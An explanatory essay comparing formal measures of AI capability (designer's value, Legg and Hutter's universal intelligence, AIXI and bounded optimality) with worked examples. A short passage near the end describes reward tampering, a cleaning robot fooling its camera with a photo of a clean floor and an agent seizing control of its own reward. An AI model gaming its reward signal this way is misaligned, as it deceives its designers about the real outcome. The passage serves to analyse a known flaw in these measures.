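# Measuring AI capability as the value of a designer's choice of program

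## What does it mean to score a program by what its designer gets from it?

Measures of machine intelligence usually treat a system's score as a property of the system itself. Under a smaller group of proposals, a program's score is the benefit its designer can expect from installing it, given what the designer wants and what the designer believes about the place where the program will run. Vanessa Kosoy stated this idea most plainly in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014), where UDT is updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice. On Kosoy's account, a program's intelligence is its value as an answer to the question "what should I program into my robot?"

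In the basic situation, a designer must install one of two programs on a machine. Once the machine is running, the designer cannot correct it, retrain it or switch it off, so everything the designer gets from it follows from that choice. Real developers do patch and retrain their systems, but each new version is another choice of the same kind, and an irreversible choice is the easiest to analyse.

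In classical decision theory, the problem is to find the best action at each moment. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued for scoring programs instead, because a machine needs time to work out the best action and because designers control only the program that generates the actions. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, similarly argued that when the surrounding world stores and runs a program, only whoever sets the initial program has a genuine choice.

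### The terms

A **program** is the code and initial data that the designer installs. A **policy** is the rule from past observations to actions that a program produces when it runs on a given machine. The same program can produce different policies on different machines because computation takes time. For example, a chess program that searches every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves if it could finish, but on an ordinary computer under tournament rules it would run out of time before making a move. On a fast enough machine, its policy would be much better.

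The **environment** is whatever the program interacts with, modelled as a process that responds to the program's actions. In Russell and Subramanian's version, it has a set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state after each action, and a filter that determines how much of the current state the program observes.

A **utility function** assigns each possible history of the world a number that measures how good that history is for the designer. Russell and Subramanian place this function outside both the program and the environment because it defines the problem the designer has to solve. Some programs contain an explicit copy of it, but a fixed routine with no representation of any goal can still bring about histories that its designer likes very much.

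**Reward** is a number that the environment sends to the program as part of its observations, and many learning programs adjust their behaviour to collect more of it. It is different from utility, though the two are easily confused. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that builds such programs, designers commonly use one reward function both to guide a program and to judge it. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) separates these two uses. Suppose a designer wants a chess program to win as many games as possible. A signal that arrives only at the end of a game is hard to learn from, so the designer might also reward the program for taking the opponent's queen. A program that captured many queens but lost most of its games would then collect a lot of reward but be worth little to its designer.

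The reward that serves a designer best can differ from the designer's own measure of success, as an experiment in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) shows. It simulated an animal on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Evolution corresponds to the designer, and the animal's fitness to the designer's utility. Fitness rose by one for every time step in which the animal was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The experiment tested 3,240 reward functions, which assigned different rewards to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and the animal learned for 75,000 steps with each. Many functions that penalised thirst led to more fitness than the best reward based on fitness alone, and no other functions did. The size of the penalty also mattered, since some rewards kept the animal free of thirst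 far more of the time but left it with less fitness.

The last ingredient is uncertainty. The designer usually does not know which environment the program will meet, and so gives each possible one a probability. An **expected value** is an average weighted by such probabilities: multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results. **Designer's value** is the expected utility to the designer of installing a given program, under the designer's probabilities about the world:

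V(P) = Σ p(E) × U(P, E)

The sum runs over every environment E that the designer considers possible. Here p(E) is the designer's probability for E, and U(P, E) is the utility of the history that results when program P runs in E on the given machine. Russell and Subramanian write the same sum with the machine as an explicit third term.

### Two programs and three environments

Suppose the designer considers three environments possible, ordered from simplest to most complex. Program A is a general learner, which starts with little knowledge of any of them and improves with experience. Program B is a fixed routine written for the most complex environment. Utility runs from 0 to 1, and the designer is fairly sure the machine will end up in the most complex environment.

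| Environment | Designer's probability | Utility with A | Utility with B | Contribution to A's value | Contribution to B's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Middle | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| Most complex | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.360 | 0.720 |
| **Designer's value** | | | | **0.445** | **0.73** |

The designer should install B, because A does poorly in the most complex environment, which the designer gives a probability of 0.90. A does better than B in the other two environments and has a higher plain average utility, at 0.70 against 0.33, but those two environments are much less probable. If they stay equally probable, B remains the better choice as long as the designer gives the most complex environment a probability above about 0.65.

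The same two programs have different values for a second designer, who gives the three environments probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. For this designer, program A is worth 0.76 and program B 0.24. A competitor who shares the first designer's probabilities but gains whatever that designer loses, so that the competitor's utility is one minus the designer's, would also prefer A, which is worth 0.555 to the competitor, while B is worth 0.27. A slower machine might change the values too, since a learner that cannot finish learning in time gets little from its ability to learn.

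Designer's value depends on the program, the machine, the designer's probabilities and the designer's utility function, whereas a program's length in bits depends on the program alone. Designer's value has no definite size until someone specifies all four, and changing any one of them can reverse a ranking. "B is better than A" is therefore incomplete without the machine, the probabilities and the utility function.

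This is hard to reconcile with the ordinary idea of intelligence as something that a person or a machine keeps from one setting to another. Kosoy's post partly accommodates it. Kosoy observes that if the model of the world used in the score is detailed enough to include the programmer, the score is literally the value of the programmer's decision. With a much simpler model, the score comes closer to a "purist" notion of intelligence that does not depend on the details of who made the program. Even then, somebody has to choose the model, and the choice affects the score.

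### How good, which is best, and how clever was the designer?

Designer's value measures only how good a particular program is. This is easy to confuse with two other questions, which program is best and how clever the designer was. In the example, B's value is 0.73, and the designer can calculate it without having heard of A.

Finding the best program means searching through everything the designer could have installed. B beats A, but a program that recognised its surroundings at once and ran A's learner in the two simpler environments and B's routine in the most complex one would be worth 0.805. Whether such a program exists depends on what the machine can hold and how fast it runs. Russell and Subramanian discuss a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory that plays chess under tournament rules. Only a finite number of programs fit into it, so at least one must have the best expected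 results, but they say they are not ready to name it. One can therefore know what a given chess program is worth without knowing how far it falls short of the best. Even the best program for a weak machine may play badly.

A program's score doesn't depend on how cleverly the designer chose it. If the designer had picked B by tossing a coin, B would still be worth 0.73 under the same probabilities. A careful designer with only poor programs to choose from will install one with a low score. The choice need not involve anyone clever. Kosoy's earlier post, *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* (2013), treats human DNA as a "decision" by natural evolution, in the same way as a programmer's decision about what code to enter into a robot.

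People confuse a designer's intelligence with the program's because a person who has a skill usually acquired it through their own intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. A chess program may play well without that ability, because the researchers who wrote it may have used their own intelligence to solve the problem. In Chollet's terms, the finished program is an artifact of the process of intelligence, and that process is the researchers' work.

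The philosopher Ned Block had taken the same thought to its extreme in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. A machine stores the list, and whenever someone types a sentence, it finds a conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be sensible whatever anyone typed, but in Block's view it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers had thought of every reply beforehand. He thought a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own rather than merely displaying its makers' intelligence, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents.

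By Block's test, program A has the better claim to be intelligent, and B looks more like the machine with the list. Designer's value depends only on what happens in the world after installation, so a utility of 0.8 counts the same whether it came from learning on the spot or from somebody's foresight. For a designer who just wants the job done, that seems right. Chollet accepts task performance as the proper measure of success when people want the system only to handle the task as originally specified. He objects to it for systems that must cope with situations their creators did not plan for. Designer's value accounts for such situations only to the extent that the designer gives them some probability. If the machine in the example ended up in a fourth environment that the designer had never thought of, the figures 0.445 and 0.73 would not indicate which program would do better there.

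### Where the proposals came from

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist, was already using the term "bounded optimality" in 1987 for making the best use of limited reasoning resources. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian turned it into a definition of the best program for a given machine and a given set of environments. They offered this as a foundation for AI research and did not present a program's value as a measure of its intelligence. Singh, Lewis and Barto in 2009 and Sorg in 2011 asked a narrower question: which reward function should a designer build into a learning program? In 2012 Orseau and Ring defined intelligence for programs that are part of the world they act on. Kosoy's two posts, published under the name Squark in April 2013 and February 2014, explicitly treated the program as somebody's decision. Both Orseau and Ring's paper and Kosoy's posts started from the best-known formal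 measure of machine intelligence, which Legg and Hutter presented in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and tried to improve on it. That measure averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and does not include a designer.

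## How do measures that average reward over all environments work?

A measure that doesn't involve a designer needs another way to choose and weight environments. Legg and Hutter informally defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

### From interaction to a single score

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent sends back an action. Legg and Hutter use "agent" to mean a policy, which may choose its actions at random with set probabilities. They illustrate the set-up with a game in which, each round, the player guesses whether two tossed coins will show zero, one or two heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head is right half the time, and no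 other policy does better. If the coins strongly favour heads, a policy that keeps count of the results and changes its guess will earn more than one that always guesses one head.

Over an endless game, rewards could add up to infinity, which would make policies impossible to compare. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually avoid this by discounting, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward of 0.7 that is ten steps away counts as about 0.42, and an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter did not want the score to depend on a hand-picked number, so they admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The expected total reward of a policy π in an environment E, written V(π, E), then lies between 0 and 1.

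Legg and Hutter took the "wide range of environments" to be every computable environment, meaning every one for which a computer program could work out the probabilities of its responses. They think this leaves out little, since standard physics contains no law that is uncomputable in this sense. But there are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. To choose the weights, Legg and Hutter used Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and then gives 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, and the measure should likewise give agents more credit, on average, for betting on simple patterns.

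**Kolmogorov complexity** makes "simple" precise. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen **reference machine**, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. An irregular string of the same length almost always has high complexity, because no short program will do. The complexity of an environment, K(E), is the length of the shortest program that computes how it responds. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, just as each extra coin toss halves the chance of producing a given sequence of heads and tails. The weight is therefore 2^(−K(E)), and the score of a policy is

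Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(E)) × V(π, E)

The sum includes every computable environment whose total reward stays within the limit. The weights add up to at most 1 because no valid program on the reference machine is the beginning of another valid program.

This formula has the same form as designer's value, but the weight comes from the length of a program instead of the designer's beliefs, and reward replaces utility. It also has no term for the machine that runs the program, since only the policy matters.

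### The two programs under the new weights

Suppose the three environments in the earlier example have complexities of one, two and three bits. Real environments would be far more complex, but these figures keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose also that each program's reward equals the utility it had for the designer.

| Environment | Weight | Reward with A | Reward with B | Contribution to A's score | Contribution to B's score |
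|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| Middle | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.025 |
| Most complex | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| **Score** | | | | **0.70** | **0.175** |

The general learner A now scores far higher than the fixed routine B, although the designer valued A at 0.445 and B at 0.73. Both programs behave as before, but the environments are weighted differently. The designer gave the most complex environment a probability of 0.90. Here its weight is only 1/8, so B's lead of 0.4 there adds 0.05 to B's total relative to A's, while A's lead of 0.8 in the simplest environment adds 0.40 to A's. The three weights add up to 7/8, which leaves at most 1/8 for all other environments together. Even if B collected full reward in all of those and A collected none, B would score only 0.30, still less than A.

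Legg and Hutter intended rankings like this one. They compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions, takes the most promising action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Deep Blue is superb at chess, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue cannot exploit even trivial patterns in other environments. The basic learner therefore gets the higher score, although somebody who needed a chess opponent would choose Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter consider this ranking reasonable for a measure of general intelligence.

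### AIXI, the highest-scoring agent

The measure grew out of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts with every computable environment E as a hypothesis, with weight 2^(−K(E)). After each observation, it raises the weights of environments that made the observation likely and lowers the rest. It then finds the course of action with the highest expected total reward under the current weights, takes the first step, and repeats the procedure. Ray Solomonoff described the predictive half, known as Solomonoff induction, in 1964. AIXI tries something new when the information would raise its expected reward later on, without a separate rule for exploring.

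By construction, no policy can score higher than AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, stresses that this advantage holds for the average over all environments. A more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks. The report adds that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a language model's architecture together with its training procedure. A fair comparison with a finished model would first give AIXI the same training data.

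Legg and Hutter use a story to explain why they care about averages. A stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. "Yes" wins the money for each of the first twelve notes. A sensible player says "Yes" again at the thirteenth, and the stranger shoots him. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said "No" and lived. Legg and Hutter still consider "Yes" the more intelligent answer, because it was most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

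No computer can run AIXI, since no program can calculate K(E) for every environment. AIXI and the measure both take their starting weights from a reference machine. Hibbard (2014) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI has the maximum score if both use the same machine.

### Is the measure objective?

Legg and Hutter describe their measure as objective and unbiased because it rests on the theory of computation rather than on any culture's or species' idea of a good test. But a program can be short on one reference machine and long on another. Their main defence is a standard theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. Any universal machine can run programs written for any other through an interpreter, so switching machines adds at most the interpreter's length to any object's complexity.

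This is more reassuring about complexities than about weights. If the interpreter is 100 bits long, an environment's complexity can rise by 100 bits, which hardly matters if it was already a million bits, but its weight can fall by a factor of 2^100. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They suggested using a very simple machine, and expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference to highly capable agents.

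Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that without some such restriction a single environment can dominate the score. Choose any environment and any small margin of error ε, and find a whole number n large enough that 2^(−n) is less than ε. Then build a new reference machine out of an ordinary one, with three rules:

- The one-bit program "1" computes the chosen environment.
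- A program that begins with between 1 and n zeros and then a 1 never finishes.
- A program that begins with n + 1 zeros runs whatever comes after them on the ordinary machine.

The new machine can still run every program the ordinary one can, provided enough zeros are put in front of it. But the chosen environment now has a complexity of one bit and a weight of 1/2, while the added zeros reduce the combined weight of all the others to less than ε. A policy's score is then half its reward in the chosen environment, plus less than ε. If the chosen environment is the most complex one in the example and n is 10, B scores about 0.40 and A about 0.20, with all the other environments together contributing less than 0.001. Changing only the reference machine has restored the designer's ranking.

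Giving all environments equal weight would not remove the problem. Hibbard considered environments with a finite number of states that never return to the same state, and gave equal weight to all those of the same size. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, because the past carries no information about the future and learning is useless. To distinguish good learners from bad ones, a measure has to give some environments more weight than others.

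Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, extended the criticism to AIXI. They define a universal prior as one that gives every computable environment a positive weight, with the weights summing to at most 1. Their "indifference prior", for an agent with a fixed lifetime, comes from a machine that scrambles the agent's actions with a string of random bits before the environment receives them. The expected reward, averaged over all such strings, is the same whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

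Their "dogmatic prior" is more damaging. It can be built around any computable policy, however poor. It assigns half its weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Under this prior, AIXI keeps to the policy unless it already expects almost no reward from doing so. It also never discovers that the penalty isn't real, because the environment with the penalty and the ordinary mixture look exactly the same to an agent that never departs from the policy. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits, AIXI can get stuck with a policy that is right on only every third bit, which is worse than random guessing.

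AIXI with a dogmatic prior can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original measure. Conversely, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory of intelligence", dependent on the choice of machine.

The theorem about interpreters does help with pure prediction. A predictor that starts from another machine's weights makes at most a fixed number of extra mistakes when the sequence is computable, because the data arrive whatever it predicts. An agent that acts sees only the consequences of what it does, so bad starting weights can keep it from seeing the evidence that would correct them. More exploration can reduce this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according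 to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were true. This may help the agent recover from bad starting weights, but it doesn't change the weights that the measure gives to environments.

### Can anyone pick a natural machine?

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so the usual reply, that a sensible measure would exclude contrived machines like these, is reasonable but incomplete. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation had no stable solution. Another proposal requires a short interpreter in both directions between a candidate machine and a standard one, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone still has to choose the standard machine.

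Their figures also suggest that such a test would accept some bad machines. If a dogmatic prior allows departures from its favoured policy only when expected reward falls below one in a thousand, ten extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one. An interpreter for running the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary one needs little more than a fixed overhead and a description of the favoured policy, and "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe.

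Two papers address the problem as it arises in prediction. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) argues that if some class of machines is especially suitable for induction, that class cannot allow arbitrary weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone settle on one machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people make because they expect others to make it too. Those who prefer another programming language would supply an interpreter. This convention could make intelligence scores from different laboratories comparable, but it would give no reason to think the agreed weights are right.

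Legg and Hutter's position seems to have softened. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and say that their use of the score is "not literal". They also report the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong guide to building systems that are useful in this one. One option they consider is to limit the tasks to those of current and future human interest, or to give such tasks more weight. That would bring the measure closer to the designer's question, since somebody would have to say what humans are interested in.

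### A version that runs on a computer

How much the machine matters in ordinary cases is partly an empirical question. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the formula into a working test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Generating environment programs at random avoids having to compute K(E), the length of the shortest program that produces environment E. Each additional bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so shorter programs appear more often in the right proportion, and a plain average of the rewards already weights them correctly. This average counts every program that produces an environment, not just the shortest.

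Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine and added an instruction for random behaviour. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's actions from an input tape and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation, to an output tape. Legg and Veness discarded programs that took more than 1,000 computation steps in any cycle, and about 90% stayed within the limit. They ran every program twice, once with the sign of the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

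They tested six kinds of agent:

- Random chooses its actions by chance.
- Freq tracks the average reward for each action and ignores observations.
- Q(0) and Q(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation.
- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation to AIXI.

Each test used 10,000 sampled programs, except those of MC-AIXI, which was much slower to run. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the scores rose in the order of the list, as Legg and Veness had expected. Shorter trials lowered the scores, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more elaborate model of the world took longer to learn. More planning effort consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. Modeling longer stretches of history seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight, although the error bars were too wide to be sure.

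The results stayed much the same when they changed the number of symbols on the tape, swapped the order of reward and observation, or allowed more computation per cycle. This is some evidence that Hibbard's worst case is far from typical. But these were small changes to the only machine they had tried, and they say that others need testing. They also tested no specialist comparable to program B. Apart from Random, all the agents were general learners, which are the least likely to change rank when the weights shift from one kind of environment to another.

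Legg and Veness also considered a much more complex reference machine, built to resemble the real world so that the chance of meeting a given challenge in the test would match its likelihood in reality. They set the idea aside because such a machine would be hard to build. Its weights would be estimates of what an agent is likely to face, like the designer's probabilities in designer's value.

### Computation, hard environments and the reward channel

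The formula ignores how much computation a program uses. A program that needs a century for each move gets the same score as one that needs a second, provided they choose the same moves. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that a definition of intelligence has no need to mention resource limits if they are unavoidable, and should not include them if they are avoidable. A rat that could learn and solve problems like a human would not count as more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. This is a persuasive argument about how to define "intelligence", but it does not help a designer who has to run the program on a particular computer. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a study of energy efficiency, replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks and makes the score depend on the hardware as well as the algorithm.

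Another complaint is that these measures give very little weight to hard environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Hibbard objects that people do not judge human intelligence this way. His 2008 paper had already suggested why Occam's razor might be the wrong basis for weighting environments. The razor favours short programs as answers to a question, but the measure uses programs as the questions, and longer ones are usually harder.

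Legg and Hutter reply that complexity is different from difficulty, since an environment could have elaborate rules and still give full reward whatever the agent does. They weight by complexity because they want to credit agents for preferring simple hypotheses, and a hypothesis describes the whole environment, including parts that don't affect reward. The weights are also limited mathematically, as Hibbard accepts, because infinitely many weights with a finite total must eventually shrink towards zero.

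Hibbard's alternative uses no weights. An agent plays a prediction game against opponents that try to be unpredictable, grouped into levels by how much computing time or memory they have. The agent's score is the highest level at which it eventually learns to predict every opponent, so early mistakes don't count. This gives proper credit for hard environments, but it would not help a program like B. Each level includes the easier opponents from the levels below, so a specialist that fails against simple opponents gets a low score.

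*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the grounds for the definition. The objection has some force, because an agent won't necessarily spend most of its time in simple environments, even if it is sensible to prefer simple hypotheses when the data leave several open. A designer who knows where the machine will be used has better evidence about which environments it will face than the length of the program that describes each one.

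Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, argues that the measure describes an agent that tries to maximise reward signals, which is a different problem from achieving goals in the real world. For example, suppose a cleaning robot's reward comes from a camera that counts clean tiles. A policy that holds a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera gets the highest possible score, even though the floor is still dirty. Soares also objects that the measure assumes a strict separation between agent and environment, so it cannot handle a game in which the heat from an agent's own computing destroys the prize.

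Legg and Hutter recognized that an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, much as a person might take drugs. They thought a more accurate model would include a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and issues the reward, but for simplicity they made it part of the environment. This works for a simulated game of chess, where the agent has no access to the code that keeps score, but less well for a robot, because any goal system would be equipment within the robot's reach. Designer's value avoids the problem in principle, because utility depends on what happens to the floor and not on what the camera reports, but a designer who checked the floor only through the same camera would still get the wrong figure.

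### What depends on the policy and what depends on the prior

The expected reward V(π, E) depends only on the policy π and the environment E, not on what a designer wants or believes. Two programs that produce the same policy get the same reward, whatever hardware they run on. A complete list of a policy's rewards, one for every computable environment, would be a property of that policy alone.

Combining a policy's rewards across environments into a single score requires weights, which come from the reference machine. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), therefore defines a policy's score only relative to a stated prior. Leike and Hutter proved that no policy does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, which would have given it a higher score under any universal prior. Wherever two policies choose different actions, there is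 a computable environment that gives full reward from then on for one policy's action and nothing for the other's, and a second environment that does the opposite. Any ranking of the two policies therefore depends on how much weight such environments receive.

Majumdar (2026) similarly concludes in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system generally intelligent has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how likely each task is, the standard of success and the resources available. In Legg and Hutter's measure, how much each task counts depends on the reference machine, which somebody has to choose.

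## What changes when the designer chooses a program for a real machine?

Legg and Hutter's measure uses a reference machine to weight the environments, but it doesn't require any machine to run the policy. A designer with a real computer is limited to the policies that computer can produce in time, which excludes most policies, however good they would be. Russell and Subramanian included this limit in their definition of the best program.

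### From choosing actions to choosing programs

Chess shows why the usual definitions of rational behaviour don't suit a real machine. A perfectly rational player would make the move with the highest expected utility at every instant, given everything it had observed. No program on an ordinary computer can play like that under tournament rules.

AI researchers had mostly settled for what Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality, which requires only that a program eventually return the move that was best when it started computing. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end meets this standard, but it may take 10^50 times too long.

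Another proposal, made by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1971, was that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the utility lost by spending time on deliberation. Under this standard, which Russell and Subramanian call metalevel rationality, a chess program would do exactly the calculations that lead to the best choice of move within the time limit. But choosing those calculations is often harder than choosing the move, and it also takes time. Rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead help in practice, but there is no reason to think they are the best possible.

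**Bounded optimality** avoids this regress by applying the standard to whole programs. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the machine can run has a higher expected utility in the environments the designer has in mind. It may still make some bad moves and useless calculations. At least one program always meets the standard, because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs, though the number can be enormous. Russell and Subramanian's chess computer, for example, has eight megabytes of memory, or 2^26 bits, which allows 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits.

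The formal definition adds the machine to designer's value. The machine M runs a program l one time step at a time. At each step it takes the program's internal state and the latest observation, and returns a new internal state and an action, which may be empty if the program is still thinking. Program and machine together therefore fix a policy, and the policy and the environment E together fix a history. The program's value in that environment is the utility of the history:

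V(l, M, E) = U(the history that results when M runs l in E)

The average over environments, weighted by the designer's probabilities, then has the same form as before:

V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

The optimal program for M has the highest V(l, M) of all the programs M can run. The perfectly rational agent achieves the highest value of the same average among all policies, including those that no program on M could produce.

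Russell and Subramanian call a policy feasible for a machine if some program on that machine produces each action at the right moment. This is much stricter than computability, which only requires a program that eventually produces each action. Good policies may be infeasible even in a simple environment. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that predicting the effects of actions can take extensive computation even when the environment has a short description. Chess, for example, has rules that fit on a page, but predicting where a move will lead can take a long search.

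The utility function U still defines the designer's problem and is separate from both the program and the environment. Russell and Subramanian treat even deadlines mainly as part of U. When a letter reaches the right bin too late, the delay matters because U depends on when the letter arrives.

Russell (2017) went further in *Defining Intelligence*, saying that no notion of rational action makes sense for a bounded system and that one can only ask which configuration would do best on average in real-world decisions. The 1995 definitions don't require going this far. They leave the perfectly rational policy well defined, so an observer with a faster computer could still say that a particular move was a mistake. But they rule out blaming the designer for that mistake if every program that avoided it would have done worse elsewhere.

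Limits on a machine can also change which behaviour is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When players with unlimited reasoning power play a fixed number of rounds, they both defect in every round at equilibrium. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that a nearly cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian count this as a result about bounded optimality in which memory is limited instead of speed.

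Some researchers have used the same reasoning to reinterpret human errors as the output of a good program on limited hardware. Russell says this requires making enough assumptions. Almost any behaviour would be optimal for some machine and some utility function, so calling a program bounded-optimal is informative only if someone has specified both beforehand.

### Three rules and an unknown deadline

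Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with a machine that can run three decision rules. Each rule takes a fixed time and then recommends an action, whose expected utility they call the rule's quality:

- r1 has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds.
- r2 has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds.
- r3 has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

A program is a sequence of rules. When the deadline arrives, the machine takes the action recommended by the best rule it has finished. If it has finished none, the utility is zero. The deadline comes without warning and is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds.

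Rule r3 gives the best answers, but it finishes in time only if the deadline falls after 7 seconds, which has probability 0.3. Its value is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Rule r2 finishes in time with probability 0.5 and is worth 0.25, while r1 finishes in time with probability 0.8 and is worth 0.16. If the machine runs all three in order, r1 finishes after 2 seconds and r2 after 7, but r3 would take until 14 seconds and never finishes in time. The sequence is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

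The table compares this case with three known deadlines and with a machine that runs twice as fast.

| Program | Deadline known: 3 s | Deadline known: 6 s | Deadline known: 10 s | Unknown, 0 to 10 s | Unknown, machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 alone | **0.2** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| r2 alone | 0 | **0.5** | 0.5 | **0.25** | 0.375 |
| r3 alone | 0 | 0 | **0.7** | 0.21 | **0.455** |
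| r1, r2, r3 in order | **0.2** | 0.2 | 0.5 | **0.25** | 0.435 |

The designer's problem is easy when the deadline is known. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program is then the single highest-quality rule that finishes in time, which is r1 for a deadline of 3 seconds, r2 for 6 and r3 for 10. A single rule is also best when each second of delay lowers the value by a fixed amount, as when a taxi is waiting. The designer then picks the rule with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its running time. At a penalty of 0.05 per second, that is r3, with a net value of 0.35.

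Because the deadline is unknown, r2 is the best single rule. On a machine twice as fast, r3 does better than r2, even though the rules, the deadlines and the designer's goal have not changed.

The sequence of three rules does no better than r2 alone, because the gain from running r1 first equals the loss. Running r1 first secures 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, which adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the expected value. It also delays r2 by 2 seconds, which loses 0.3 if the deadline falls between 5 and 7 seconds and so lowers the expected value by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If r1 had a quality of 0.3 instead, r1 followed by r2 would be worth 0.30, more than any single rule, because the quick, rough answer would add more than the delay loses.

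### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian applied this to a simulated mail-sorting machine. The machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin, and it has to act before the next letter arrives. Sorting a letter correctly has a utility of 1, and sorting it wrongly has a utility of 0. The machine can also reject a letter, which takes no time and is at least as good as sorting it wrongly.

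An existing sorter used a single neural network on a chip. In the simulation, the designer could choose from 40 networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assumed that accuracy rises quickly with run time and then levels off, following the formula 1 − e^(−0.9t). A one-second network would read about 59% of postcodes correctly, a two-second network about 83% and a five-second network about 99%. Under these conditions, running a short network before a longer one should be worthwhile.

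They compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network and with two rules of thumb. One rule picked the network that would finish in time for 50% of letters, and the other picked the network that would finish in time for 90%. Both the best sequence and the best single network achieved the most utility per second at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better. The 90% rule did badly when letters arrived an average of three seconds or less apart. The 50% rule did about as well as the best single network only when letters arrived very fast, and did far worse when they arrived an average of more than five seconds apart.

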